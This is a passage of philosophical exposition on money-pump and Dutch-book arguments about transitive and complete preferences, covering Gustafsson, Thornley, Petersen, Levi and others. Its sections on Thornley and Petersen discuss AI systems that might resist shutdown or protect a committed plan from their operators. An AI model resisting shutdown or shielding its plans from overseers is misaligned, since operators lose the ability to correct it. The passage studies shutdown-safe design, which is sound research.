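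This answer shows that the rule relies on a small part of transitivity. Sameness is transitive, so the indifference that the rule requires must be transitive too, or the rule would contradict itself. A person whose indifference between neighbouring cups is not required by the rule can accept this, because it does not restrict her own indifferences.

### Does the rule assume what it was meant to prove?

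The rule requires a judgement about what it is rational to care about, which the money-pump argument can't provide. We have to decide whether A− after a missed chance is the same outcome as any other A− before we can say whether the coffee drinker paid for something she could have had for free. A utility function doesn't help, because we have to make the same decision before assigning utilities.

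But this judgement differs from the conclusion, because it concerns only one pair of outcomes, with the same cup and the same money, and isn't about cycles. The ornament buyer's preferences are cyclic because of the colours she can see in the boxes. That reason doesn't make missed chances important, so she can accept that they aren't. The same is true of the coffee drinker, whose reasons are taste and sugar. The rule therefore doesn't beg the question against either of them.

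Gustafsson's argument does beg the question against someone who thinks that the value of an option depends on what else was available, even when this changes nothing else about the outcome. That view gives them a reason both to have cyclic preferences and to reject his use of the rule. Gustafsson can say that caring about alternatives for their own sake is irrational, but the money pump doesn't support that claim.

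Regret makes the judgement harder. Suppose the agent with the millions finds ending up with nothing worse if she has passed up a guaranteed million. Let $1 million have utility 1, $3 million 2.4, ordinary nothing 0 and nothing with regret −0.5. The certain million is then worth 1, and an even chance of $3 million is worth 0.5 × 2.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.95, so she takes the million. When neither option is certain, a one-in-three chance of $3 million is worth 0.8 and a two-in-three chance of $1 million about 0.67, so she prefers the chance of $3 million. A utility function that includes regret therefore fits the preferences that seemed to violate independence.

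She still pays the exploiter in the game with the die and the coin:

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Pay $1 and keep the ticket | 0.80, less the value of a dollar |
| Refuse to pay, then take the million if the die allows | 0.67 |
| Refuse both offers | 0.63 |

If outcomes consist only of money, she has paid for a ticket that she could have kept for free. But she counts regret as part of an outcome, and refusing both offers is the worst of the three plans by that description because it exposes her to regret if the coin lands tails. She pays a dollar to ensure that nobody offers her the million, and avoiding that offer is worth more than a dollar to her. The no-pump proof holds for her, and she has chosen the best plan available.

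So whether the exploiter has pumped her depends on whether her regret is rational. If she would lie awake for weeks thinking about the million, she has a good reason to treat the two ways of getting nothing as different outcomes, since it is reasonable to want to avoid misery. If she wouldn't be upset, and ranks one below the other only because a million had been on offer, Gustafsson would presumably say she is counting a sunk cost. She behaves the same way and loses the same dollar in both cases, so the payment can't show whether her regret is rational.

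## Whether avoiding exploitation requires complete preferences

A shopper can't say whether she would rather have an apple or an orange. She doesn't like them equally, because then she would choose the orange if the apple cost a cent, and she is still unsure at that price. No utility function fits her preferences. Treating "unsure" as "equal" would give the orange, the free apple and the one-cent apple the same utility, although she prefers the free apple to the one-cent apple. The proof that utility maximisers are safe from pumps therefore doesn't apply to her, and neither does the pump against cyclic preferences, because her preferences contain no cycle.

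Gustafsson includes this insensitivity to small payments in his definition of a preferential gap, because gaps would otherwise make no practical difference. If all of a utility maximiser's indifferences turned into gaps and nothing else changed, she would choose as before and be no easier to exploit. He therefore stipulates that a gap remains when some small cost is added to at least one of the options. He also assumes, as a requirement of rationality, that if a gap remains when a cost is added to one option, it also remains when some cost is added to the other. The shopper can accept this because her difficulty comes from how different the fruits are, whichever one costs a cent.

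Philosophers often use such cases to argue that preferences can be incomplete. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out the exact conditions under which insensitivity to a small change reveals a gap in someone's preferences. They conclude that this insensitivity need not make rational choice impossible, and that it arguably does so only if the person's preferences are complete. The fruit example suggests why. If the shopper ranked every pair, she would have to rank the orange equal to both apples while preferring one apple to the other, as the traveller does with Austin and Boston. If her preferences have a gap instead, the same choices violate only completeness.

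### A pump that permits the loss

In the Single-Souring Money Pump, the shopper starts with the apple and knows about two offers in advance:

1. The exploiter offers an orange for her apple. If she refuses, she keeps the apple and the offers end.
2. If she accepts, he offers her the apple back for the orange and a cent.

Suppose someone with incomplete preferences has an apple. She doesn't prefer it to an orange, so she may accept an offer to swap them. She doesn't prefer the orange to the apple minus a cent, so she may then pay a cent to swap back. If she makes both trades, she has paid a cent for an apple she could have kept for free. But she may also refuse either trade, and if she stops after the first, the exploiter has only swapped an orange for an apple.

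Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. A pump is non-forcing if going along is never irrational but the agent could also rationally refuse at some step. Rationality requires the coffee drinker to pay in the Upfront Money Pump, but only permits the shopper to pay in this one. On Gustafsson's definition, a pump that forces someone to pay a single cent is still forcing, although *On Money-Pump Arguments* defines forcing pumps as those that can extract any sum.

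### From a permitted loss to a rule of caution

A non-forcing pump is a poor way to make money, but it still raises a difficulty. Accepting both offers seems irrational, yet neither acceptance seems irrational on its own. Gustafsson resolves this by blaming the first one:

1. Making both trades is irrational.
2. If a series of choices is irrational and the beliefs and preferences behind it are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational.
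3. It can't be the second. By then the free apple is gone, and by Decision-Tree Separability only the remaining options matter, neither of which she prefers.
4. So the first trade is irrational if she goes on to make the second.
5. What she will in fact do later can't affect whether a choice is rational now. So the first trade is irrational even if she would keep the orange.

The second step assumes that the agent's preferences are not already irrational. This assumption is harmless, because if they were, the argument for completeness would not need a money pump.

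Gustafsson also appeals to regret. Suppose an agent trades an apple for an orange, then pays a cent to trade back. She can regret giving up the apple she had for free, which she prefers to the apple minus a cent, but she can't regret giving up the orange, because she doesn't prefer it to what she has now. But the loss requires both trades, and she may see nothing wrong with the first and blame the second.

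The result is the rule of caution that Gustafsson also uses against the traveller. The shopper must refuse any option that could leave her with a soured version of her current item and could not lead to anything she prefers to that item. She therefore keeps the apple and avoids the Single-Souring pump.

The rule forbids some harmless behaviour. Suppose someone has free coffee at home, and a nearby café sells tea and the same coffee for a dollar. She can't rank the tea against the coffee at either price. If the walk doesn't matter to her, the rule forbids her from going out for tea, because once there she might pay for the coffee instead. She can object that she intends to buy the tea. Gustafsson replies that his argument makes no assumption about how confident she is of her later choice. Her confidence would help only if it were irrational for her to order coffee after deciding on tea, and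 separability rules that out.

### The Precaution Money Pump

Caution protects the shopper from one exploiter but leaves her open to another, who uses the Precaution Money Pump. She again starts with the apple, and the series of offers ends as soon as she accepts one. The pump requires that she still can't rank the orange against the apple minus two cents.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she does |
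|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth: an orange for the apple and a cent | Orange minus a cent | Apple | Either, because she has no preference |
| Third: an orange for the apple | Orange | Apple, or orange minus a cent | Accepts, because refusing could leave her with a soured orange and with nothing she prefers to the orange |
| Second: two cents to keep the apple | Apple minus two cents | Orange, by way of the third offer | Either, because she has no preference |
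| First: one cent to keep the apple | Apple minus a cent | Apple minus two cents, or orange | Accepts, because refusing could cost her two cents and lead to nothing she prefers to the apple minus a cent |

So she pays a cent for an apple she could have kept by refusing all four offers. Gustafsson adds that if small changes in money don't alter her preferences, a longer version of the scheme can ruin her. The exploiter first offers to go away for a large sum, and if she refuses, she faces many rounds of the same scheme with gradually smaller payments.

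The recommended choices don't always end the series, because she may refuse the second offer. Gustafsson therefore needs a longer argument to avoid assuming that she would trust herself after a mistake. He first supposes that she could rationally reach every offer. She might then make either choice at the fourth, so caution makes refusing the third irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Next he supposes that she could rationally reach only the first three. She would then have to accept the third, so she might make either choice at the second, and caution makes refusing the first irrational, which is again a contradiction. Finally, he supposes that she could rationally reach only the first two. She would then have to pay two cents at the second, so she should pay one cent at the first. Refusing the first offer is therefore irrational.

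Compared with the argument against cycles, this one no longer needs the premise that a strict preference leaves room for a small cost, but it adds five others:

| Added premise | What it claims | Could the shopper accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | A gap survives some small cost on at least one side | Yes, as part of the meaning of "gap" |
| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | If it survives a cost on one side, it survives one on the other | Yes |
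| Irrationality of Single Sourings | Making both trades in the first pump is irrational | Yes |
| Rational Decomposition | An irrational series contains an irrational choice, unless the beliefs or preferences behind it are irrational | Yes, since she can make only one choice at a time |
| Future-Choice Independence | What she will in fact do later doesn't affect whether a choice is rational now | Yes, if what she expects and intends may still matter |

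The last three are needed only to derive the rule of caution, so anyone who already accepts the rule can drop them. None of the five is itself the claim that gaps are irrational. The weak point is separability. The rule of caution depends on it, and the argument relies on it more heavily here than in the case against the coffee drinker. If the coffee drinker refuses every offer in the Upfront Money Pump, she has to keep A at the end although she prefers C. The shopper can refuse all four offers without ever choosing something she prefers less, so she has a plan that costs her nothing and that she never wants to abandon. Gustafsson calls keeping to this plan the Conservative Approach to resolute choice.

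### Thornley's criticism

The philosopher Elliott Thornley builds on this difference in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI safety had often claimed that theorems show an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would leave the agent better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none. These writers inferred that advanced AI systems would be utility maximisers, which might resist attempts to shut them down. Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found none that proves the claim about dominated strategies.

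| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | An agent maximises expected utility if its preferences satisfy certain axioms | They don't mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose beliefs break the laws of probability, or who revises them wrongly, will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They put no limits on preferences |
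| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain axioms behave like probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor losses |
| Complete Class Theorem | A policy escapes domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule out none of the possible circumstances | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |
| Omohundro's derivation (2007) | It claims to derive utility maximisation from a lack of vulnerabilities | It overlooks completeness and continuity |

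The Complete Class Theorem comes closest, but it doesn't cover the shopper's case. Steve Omohundro's derivation, which Thornley thinks is the original source of the claim, treats preferences without cycles as though they were transitive and ranked every pair of options. The shopper's preferences contain no cycles, but they don't rank the apple against the orange.

Thornley adds that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false. This is partly a matter of wording, since listing the assumptions as premises turns such an argument into a theorem. His more important claim is that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a good reason to reject one of these assumptions. Such an agent can follow a simple rule of never choosing an option that it prefers less than one it has already turned down.

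In the Single-Souring pump, the shopper turns down the apple when she takes the orange. She prefers having the apple for free to having it for a cent, so the rule forbids her to buy it back, and she keeps the orange. If she refuses the first trade, she keeps the apple, and either way she pays nothing.

The rule also works in the Precaution pump. If the shopper has refused to pay one cent, she won't pay two. If she has refused the free orange, she won't pay a cent for one. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to the apple or the orange, both free. The rule doesn't itself forbid her to pay at the first offer, because she hasn't yet turned anything down. But once she foresees where refusing leads, caution favours refusing. Paying would leave her with the apple minus a cent, which is worse than the free apple and no better than the free orange.

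Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance and uses backward induction. Suppose the shopper turned down X and later faced a choice between Y, which she likes less than X, and Z, which she likes less than Y. The rule would forbid Y, although she prefers it to Z. But by transitivity she also prefers X to Z, so turning down X could lead only to something worse. She would have foreseen this and taken X.

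Both foresight and transitivity matter. A job-seeker who turns down a $50,000 job, hoping for something better, may then have to choose between $40,000 and unemployment. She prefers the job she turned down to either, so the rule forbids both. The rule doesn't help the coffee drinker either. If she has refused B in the Upfront Money Pump, the rule forbids her to take C, because she prefers B to C. She must then keep A, even though she prefers C to A.

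Thornley suspects that if the argument for completeness fails, no money-pump argument supports the other axioms, because Gustafsson assumes completeness in arguing for them. In an earlier paper, *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson argued that the money pump for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C but doesn't rank A and C need not take C at the last offer of the Upfront Money Pump. But neither the argument against full cycles nor the pump with the die relies on completeness. If rational preferences may be incomplete, money pumps would not establish all of expected utility theory, but they could still rule out some preferences.

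### Petersen's result

Thornley cared about gaps because he has proposed designing AI systems that have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that they have no motive to interfere with the shutdown button. The AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that agents with gaps would follow dominated strategies. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) set out to show that this is false.

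Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss and it never voluntarily accepts one or passes up a sure gain. The results require only that the agent's preferences be strongly acyclic: if each option in a chain is at least as preferred as the next, and at least one of these preferences is strict, the chain never leads back to its start. The shopper satisfies this condition. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste fails it because she finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, but strictly prefers C to A, which completes a cycle.

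She then follows a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice she rules out every plan that she likes less than another available plan, along with any plan she ranks equal to one she has ruled out. From the rest, she picks any plan that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier point. At the start of the Precaution pump, this leaves only the plans that end with the free apple or the free orange. If she reaches the fourth offer, she has no preference between the apple and the orange minus a cent, but she rejects the orange minus a cent because she could have had the orange for free.

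Petersen proves that an agent who follows the rule is invulnerable in any finite decision tree, even under uncertainty. The result holds whether the agent looks for the best plan afresh at each choice or predicts its later choices by backward induction. Only for an agent that plans afresh does the proof require that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

One of Petersen's results seems to contradict Gustafsson. It is that no forcing pump works on such an agent when there is no uncertainty, even if the agent considers each trade in isolation. But Petersen and Gustafsson define forcing differently. Petersen counts a step as forced only if a strict preference compels it. In the Precaution pump, the shopper accepts the first offer because of the rule of caution, although she doesn't prefer what she gets to every possible outcome of refusing. The proof therefore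 shows that her preferences alone don't compel her to pay, but it doesn't rule out that rationality requires caution.

The condition on cycles may exclude many actual people. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports incomplete and intransitive preferences together in its data on choice under uncertainty. It notes that earlier theoretical work had shown that incomplete preferences whose strict part contains cycles are coherent in principle. Coherent here means that a consistent model of the preferences exists, which does not make them safe from pumps. A gap in the coffee drinker's preferences does not protect her if she also has a cycle among other options.

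Incomplete preferences can also cause problems that don't involve exploitation. Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes a consumer who can't rank her present holdings against gaining four apples and losing two oranges, or against gaining four oranges and losing two apples. An even chance of the two trades brings her one extra apple and one extra orange on average, which she would like, but she prefers neither result to what she has. Lederman shows that independence conflicts with the principle that she should not prefer the gamble in such a case. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) defends preferring a gamble that offers the same chances of better outcomes, even if it might not turn out better.

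### Does it matter what she turned down?

Thornley's rule and Petersen's both violate separability. For example, two shoppers each have an orange. One brought hers from home, and the other has just swapped an apple for hers. An exploiter offers each an apple in exchange for her orange and a cent. The first may accept, but the rules forbid the second to, although both have the same fruit, preferences and options. On Gustafsson's view, the second shopper is basing her choice on a sunk cost.

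*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences seems to assume agents have no memory. The objection is weak there, because the coffee drinker can remember everything and still prefer C at the last offer. It is stronger against the argument for complete preferences. When the shopper's preferences don't settle whether to buy the apple back, remembering that she had it for free can settle it without going against any of her preferences.

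The usual reasons for separability don't clearly count against this use of memory. The man who sits through a bad film because he has paid for it, and the agent who turns down the million because of a five or six that never came up, both let the past lead them to choose what they prefer less. A shopper could accept the weaker principle that the past must never lead her to choose what she prefers less, and still let it decide between options she can't rank. This principle is enough to predict the coffee drinker's choices in the Upfront Money Pump, but not to derive the rule of caution.

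The defender of completeness can ask what reason the agent has to keep to her rule once she has swapped the free apple for the orange. Buying the apple back would give her something she doesn't rank below the orange, so breaking the rule wouldn't leave her worse off by her present preferences. She has to answer that the two trades together would cost her a cent for nothing, and that she can still prevent this. If that is a reason to keep to the rule, buying the apple back is the irrational choice and the first swap was harmless. If it isn't, Gustafsson is right to blame the first swap.

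Whether his argument begs the question depends on why someone has gaps in her preferences. The shopper has one because the fruits are so different, a reason unrelated to the past. But gaps make separability harder to accept in exactly the cases where the argument uses it. Someone who ranks everything can ignore the past without losing money, because any small payment settles a choice between options she ranks equally. Someone with gaps often has to choose between options she doesn't rank, and if she ignores the past, she may waste money. So if she thinks gaps are reasonable, she has her own reason to let her past choices guide her in those cases.

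### Acting as if preferences were complete

Another reply is that the rules do keep the shopper safe, but by removing her gaps in practice. Once she has taken the orange over the apple, she always refuses the apple minus a cent, just as someone who preferred the orange would. After enough such choices, she might behave like a person who ranks everything. Petersen calls this the Trammelling Concern.

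Petersen answers that choosing an option doesn't mean one had to choose it. Suppose a mule can't rank hay against water, and the two are in different directions. Once it starts towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. If an agent foresees the choices it may face, following one acceptable plan doesn't mean the others were unacceptable at the outset. If it meets choices it had never considered, its earlier choices can narrow what it accepts later, but only when new options appear. Even then, the number of options it can't rank against one another limits the narrowing, however many choices it faces.

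In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that this only moves the problem to the start, when the agent picks a plan, because the agent then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. With a shutdown button, he cares about what the system does, and a system committed to a plan might protect that plan from its operators. Petersen agreed that having several acceptable plans is not enough to make a system safe to shut down, and said that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions for that purpose.

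Petersen also denied that one can infer complete preferences from the agent's choices. Suppose the shopper can have an apple, an apple with a cent, or an orange, and takes the orange. If this showed that she preferred the orange to the apple with a cent, she could not choose the apple with a cent when offered the same three again, but she might. If it showed that she ranked the two equally, she would have to prefer the orange to the plain apple, yet she might choose the apple when offered only those two. An observer who inferred complete preferences from one choice could therefore predict the next one wrongly. Wentworth's point still holds within a single plan, where she doesn't face the same choice afresh.

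Wentworth also described an agent with gaps in its preferences as a group of subagents who make a change only if none of them objects. He suggested that the subagents might bargain and so commit the agent to more complete preferences. For example, a couple who can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea might settle on the mountains when it snows and the sea when it is hot. Petersen replied that the agent could have no reason to make such a commitment unless it preferred the result to what it would otherwise get, and that the proofs rule out this preference. He asked Wentworth for an example. But he conceded that collusion between subagents looked like the main early obstacle to building an agent with gaps out of them.

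The shopper could avoid the dispute by adopting and following a complete ranking that agrees with all the preferences she already has. Strong acyclicity guarantees that one exists. She would no longer need to remember what she had turned down, and no finite pump would work on her if her new ranking came with a utility function. But many rankings would do equally well. Some put the orange above the apple and others do the reverse, and her preferences give her no reason to choose between them. Whichever she picked, she would sometimes have to pay a cent to get one fruit instead of the other, although she still couldn't say which she would rather have.

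## What being exploitable shows about preferences

In the Upfront Money Pump, the coffee drinker pays a cent to keep a cup she already owned. Someone can grant that she will pay and still ask why the payment counts against her preferences. The answer depends on what was wrong with paying.

Perhaps the fault is that she ended up with one option while preferring another that she could have had. If so, the argument begs the question. Her preferences among A, B and C form a cycle, so whichever cup she takes, she prefers another. Any choice from the three therefore breaks a rule against ending up with a less preferred option. The ornament buyer thinks her own cycle is reasonable, so she must already believe that people may sometimes take one thing while preferring another, and she has no reason to accept the rule. If she did accept it, the exploiter would add nothing to the argument, because her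 cycle would conflict with the rule even if no one offered her a trade.

The rule also classifies some people with plainly reasonable preferences as irrational. Suppose a benefactor asks a woman to name a whole number and promises to pay her that many dollars. Whatever number she names, she would prefer to have named a larger one, but only because she prefers more money to less, which nobody would call irrational.

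### One choice instead of several

Gustafsson's 2013 argument uses this rule without the trades. Levy (2014) describes its appeal in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*. If the dean's candidate has to pick one of the three jobs in a single choice, he will prefer another job to whichever one he picks, and foresight and planning can't help him because there are no later offers to foresee or refuse.

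Levy objects that the candidate's preferences between pairs of jobs don't determine what he prefers when all three are available. Gustafsson had answered a similar worry by saying that we needn't know which job the candidate would pick, only that he must pick one. Levy accepts that he must pick one, but argues that he is bound to be dissatisfied with it only if his preferences between pairs still apply to the larger set.

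The man choosing a holiday, for example, can happily pick Rome when home, Rome and the mountains are all available, because a trip to Rome then looks cultured rather than cowardly. His preferences aren't really cyclic once we describe his outcomes fully, so Levy adds a second case. This person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and sees no difference between C when the alternative is A and C when the alternative is B. Her preferences are cyclic, but she may still regard C differently when A and B are both available. If she does, she can pick A without wishing she had taken C.

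It is hard to see why she should care that she had two alternatives if she doesn't care which one she had, but Levy's objection doesn't depend on her caring. Levy mentions that the economist Kenneth Arrow restricted preference to choices between two things, and on that view her preferences leave open the choice from three.

The Upfront Money Pump avoids this difficulty because backward induction turns each offer into a choice between two options. Ahmed still objects that the agent should judge each choice by all the options within reach, but then the dispute is about backward induction.

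The trades also leave her with a loss that she can recognise without giving up her cycle. She ends with A−, which is her own cup and a cent less in her purse, and her reasons for the cycle, taste and sugar, don't make the cent worth losing. A defender of the argument can therefore start from a less disputed claim, that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. The ornament buyer can accept this claim and still think that people may sometimes take a less preferred option. The woman naming a number doesn't violate the claim, because she misses a larger gain but gives up nothing she already has.

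### Is the loss itself the fault?

On a practical reading of the argument, cyclic preferences are irrational because they cost money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to the same reading of Dutch book arguments, including that a clever bookmaker may never turn up and that the victim can refuse to bet if one does.

He might also take the wrong side. If someone bought the bets on Brazil and France from the football fan for 60 cents and sold her the either-team bet for 50, she would be 10 cents better off whoever won. The philosopher Alan Hájek used this symmetry to construct a "Czech Book" argument, which concludes that people ought to break the laws of probability because they could then be certain to win. He also showed how to block it, by assuming that people accept bets that favour them as well as bets they consider exactly fair. People who obey the laws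 can then win for certain too, if somebody offers them generous enough bets, so such gains are no longer a reason to break the laws.

Refusing to trade helps less in the Upfront Money Pump than in a Dutch book. If the coffee drinker refuses the first offer, she expects to end up with B, which she likes less than A−. To keep A for free, she must also refuse two later trades that she would prefer to make.

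Gustafsson answers the objection that an exploiter may never appear. He denies that there is any rational luck, that is, that luck can affect whether someone is rational. Two people who drive home equally drunk are equally reckless, even if only one of them meets another car. In the same way, if an exploiter's victim has irrational preferences, so does someone with the same preferences whom nobody ever exploits. Gustafsson says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects, so his argument doesn't depend on how common exploiters are.

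But the comparison only shows that a verdict on one person's preferences also applies to the other's. We still need a reason to think the victim's preferences are at fault. A critic could say that she faces a rational dilemma, in which every option is irrational even though nothing is wrong with her attitudes. Gustafsson's Principle of Preferential Invulnerability rules this out, because it treats any preferences that force an irrational choice as irrational.

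The coffee drinker would escape her trouble by giving up one preference. This shows that her preferences contribute to the trouble, but not that any of them is mistaken. To give one up, she would have to ignore either a difference she can taste or her wish to eat less sugar. If dilemmas are possible, the argument shows only that her preferences can be inconvenient.

### Valuing the same thing in two ways

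On another reading, the loss is a symptom of inconsistency. Armendt points out that just before Ramsey mentioned the cunning bettor, he objected that if someone's beliefs broke the laws of probability, his choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", which Ramsey called absurd. The philosopher Brian Skyrms took this to be the real fault and the sure loss to be an illustration of it. Similarly, in a passage that Levy quotes, David Lewis remarks that sneaky bookmakers are rare and one can refuse to deal with them, but that holding contradictory opinions about the same transaction is irrational whether or not it is risky.

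Armendt calls the fault "divided-mind inconsistency": giving the same thing two different values at the same time and letting both guide one's choices. A bookmaker exploits it by selling the thing at the higher value and buying it back at the lower one. The inconsistency is there even without a bookmaker, so the scarcity of bookmakers is no objection. Armendt thinks it is hard to find a more basic principle from which to argue against the inconsistency, and he doesn't condemn it for being costly. He allows that it may be a minor flaw, and that a large enough reward could make it worth having.

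The official who compares the same two programmes by lives saved and then by deaths is a clear case of this inconsistency. The football fan is another if she values two bets together at the sum of their separate prices, because she then values the pair differently from the equivalent either-team bet.

It is harder to find anything that the coffee drinker values in two ways. She ranks A above B and below C, but those are comparisons with different things. She ranks C above A when she compares them directly, and her preferences for A over B and for B over C commit her to the opposite ranking only if preferences are transitive. The three swaps that bring her back to A may be worth something to her considered separately and nothing considered together, but that amounts to valuing the same thing in two ways only if we assume value additivity, which she has no reason to grant.

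Ramsey didn't try to prove transitivity in this way. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, quotes him as saying that beliefs that break the laws of probability also violate laws of preference. Ramsey's example of such a law is that preference is transitive. His reasoning gives people who accept the laws of preference a reason to accept the laws of probability. Applied to the coffee drinker, it would imply only that she is inconsistent because her preferences are not transitive. So on the reading that makes the best sense of Dutch books, the money-pump argument for transitivity does little more than make the violation vivid.

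Christensen is dissatisfied with this reading even for beliefs. Someone who is more confident that she will have sausages tonight than that she will have sausages or pasta is making a mistake about dinner, and would be making it even if she had no preferences and never wanted to bet. He therefore proposes that a degree of belief justifies regarding certain odds as fair, other things being equal, whether or not the believer wants to bet at them. If someone could work out in advance how to use those odds to guarantee the believer a loss, the odds are defective, and so are the beliefs that justify them.

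He considers whether this is circular, since expected utility theory prescribes this link between beliefs and fair odds and already requires beliefs to obey the laws of probability. He answers that people can find the link plausible without knowing those laws. He admits that the two intuitions may have a common source, but he thinks this is normal when we support a general rule by showing that it fits our judgements about particular cases. He doesn't claim to have a conclusive proof.

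A defender of transitivity could argue similarly that cyclic preferences fit badly with most people's judgement that nobody should pay for what they could have kept for free. This argument gives someone undecided about cycles some reason to reject them. It is unlikely to move the ornament buyer, who feels more certain about what she sees in the boxes than about any principle linking exploitation to irrational preferences.

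### Can a series of choices prove anything?

Isaac Levi argued in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002) that money pumps fail to show that rational preferences contain no cycles. In *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006), Rabinowicz says that Levi accepts arguments from bets that someone considers all at once, but thinks that arguments from choices made at different times have no force.

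Levi also held that a person who is deliberating about what to do can't at the same time predict what she will do. Rabinowicz doubts this. Levi's claim matters for money pumps because backward induction requires the coffee drinker to predict her later choices. If she can already settle those choices at the first offer, then on Levi's view she should decide about them instead of predicting them, and she can decide to keep A. If she can't settle them yet, she can predict them, but then keeping A for free doesn't seem to be among her options. Gustafsson replies that, in this second case, her own cyclic preferences prevent her from keeping A.

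Rabinowicz thinks that both kinds of argument have some force, but less than their defenders claim. He observes that exploiters succeed only against people who decide about each offer separately. The football fan would refuse the bookmaker's three bets if she considered them together, and the coffee drinker would refuse to pay if she could settle all her choices at the start. He therefore concludes only that people who want to be able to decide one thing at a time had better satisfy the rules. He thinks arguments from series of choices have slightly more force than arguments from simultaneous bets, because coordinating decisions over time is harder than considering several bets at once.

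His brainwashing example, worked out in full, shows why he doesn't treat exploitability as proof of irrationality. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one-in-five chance that someone will brainwash her tomorrow, leaving her at most 50% confident in some claim. She thinks that if this happens, the claim will still have a 75% chance of being true. A bookmaker offers her three bets:

1. Today she pays 1 unit for a bet that pays 5 if her confidence falls to 50% or less.
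2. Today she pays 15 for a bet that pays 20 if the claim is true. He refunds her money if her confidence doesn't fall.
3. If her confidence does fall, he pays her 10 tomorrow for a bet on which she owes him 20 if the claim is true.

Each bet is at least fair by her own estimates when he offers it, but together they cost her one unit whatever happens:

| What happens | First bet | Second bet | Third bet | Total |
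|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her confidence falls and the claim is true | +4 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| Her confidence falls and the claim is false | +4 | −15 | +10 | −1 |
| Her confidence doesn't fall | −1 | 0 | No bet | −1 |

Foresight doesn't protect her if the bookmaker adds a tiny bonus to each bet and will offer the third one whatever she does today. She can't stop her brainwashed self from taking it, so she may as well accept the other two and collect their bonuses. Yet she is right to distrust the beliefs she may have tomorrow. Christensen makes the same point about people who expect to take drugs, develop a mental illness or forget trivial facts.

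A defender of money pumps can reply that the woman loses because her opinions change, while the coffee drinker's preferences stay the same throughout. This difference is real and makes the coffee drinker's loss look more like her own doing, but it doesn't refute Rabinowicz's conditional conclusion. The coffee drinker would still lose nothing if she could decide about all the offers together and keep to her decision. To reach an unconditional verdict, Gustafsson has to argue, as he does against resolute choice, that a rational person wouldn't keep to such a decision.

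Rabinowicz doesn't think that rationality requires people to be resolute either, so he can't blame the coffee drinker for choosing one offer at a time. He says that transitivity has a strong claim to be a requirement of rationality, and believes Levi largely agrees, but he thinks that establishing it takes some argument other than a money pump. He and Levi disagree about whether money pumps support even the conditional conclusion.

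### Infinitely many favourable bets

If being exploitable shows that preferences are irrational, nobody with rational preferences should be exploitable. But *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) describes cases in which people who maximise expected utility seem to be exploitable.

In one of them, a gambler values every dollar equally. A stranger in St Petersburg will toss a coin until it lands tails, and offers him an endless list of bets on when that will happen. After the first bet, each possible loss is $2 more than twice the previous one, and each possible win is $3 more than twice the previous one.

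| Bet | He loses | He wins | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes up | $3 if tails first comes up on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails first comes up on toss 1 | $9 if tails first comes up on toss 2 | 25 cents |
| 3 | $10 if tails first comes up on toss 2 | $21 if tails first comes up on toss 3 | 12.5 cents |
| 4 | $22 if tails first comes up on toss 3 | $45 if tails first comes up on toss 4 | 6.25 cents |

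Every bet is favourable, so he accepts them all. If tails first comes up on toss 1, he wins $3 and loses $4. If it first comes up on toss 2, he wins $9 and loses $10. If it first comes up on any later toss, he also loses $1 overall, and if it never comes up, he loses $1 on the first bet. He is therefore certain to lose a dollar. Had he stopped after any finite number of bets, his average profit would have been positive, and it would have approached $2 as the number of bets grew.

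Arntzenius and colleagues consider it ad hoc to ban infinite cases from decision theory, so they refuse to do so. They also reject the idea that the gambler's choices are each rational but irrational as a series, because people only face particular choices at particular times. They think that Dutch books prove nothing in infinite cases, and that perfectly rational people may need to bind themselves in advance to avoid a sure loss.

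Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, takes them to rely on the general principle that it doesn't count against a way of choosing if it leads to disaster only for people who can't bind themselves. He shows that this principle has surprising implications for other debates and suggests rejecting it. Defenders of money pumps have a particular reason to reject it, because it would excuse the violation of independence by the agent with the millions. She too would keep her dollar if she could bind herself to refuse both offers.

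Gustafsson argues that foresight protects the coffee drinker from an endless series of offers. It also protects the gambler if the stranger stops offering bets as soon as the gambler refuses one. Accepting every bet would cost the gambler a dollar and refusing the first costs nothing, so rationality can't require him to accept them all.

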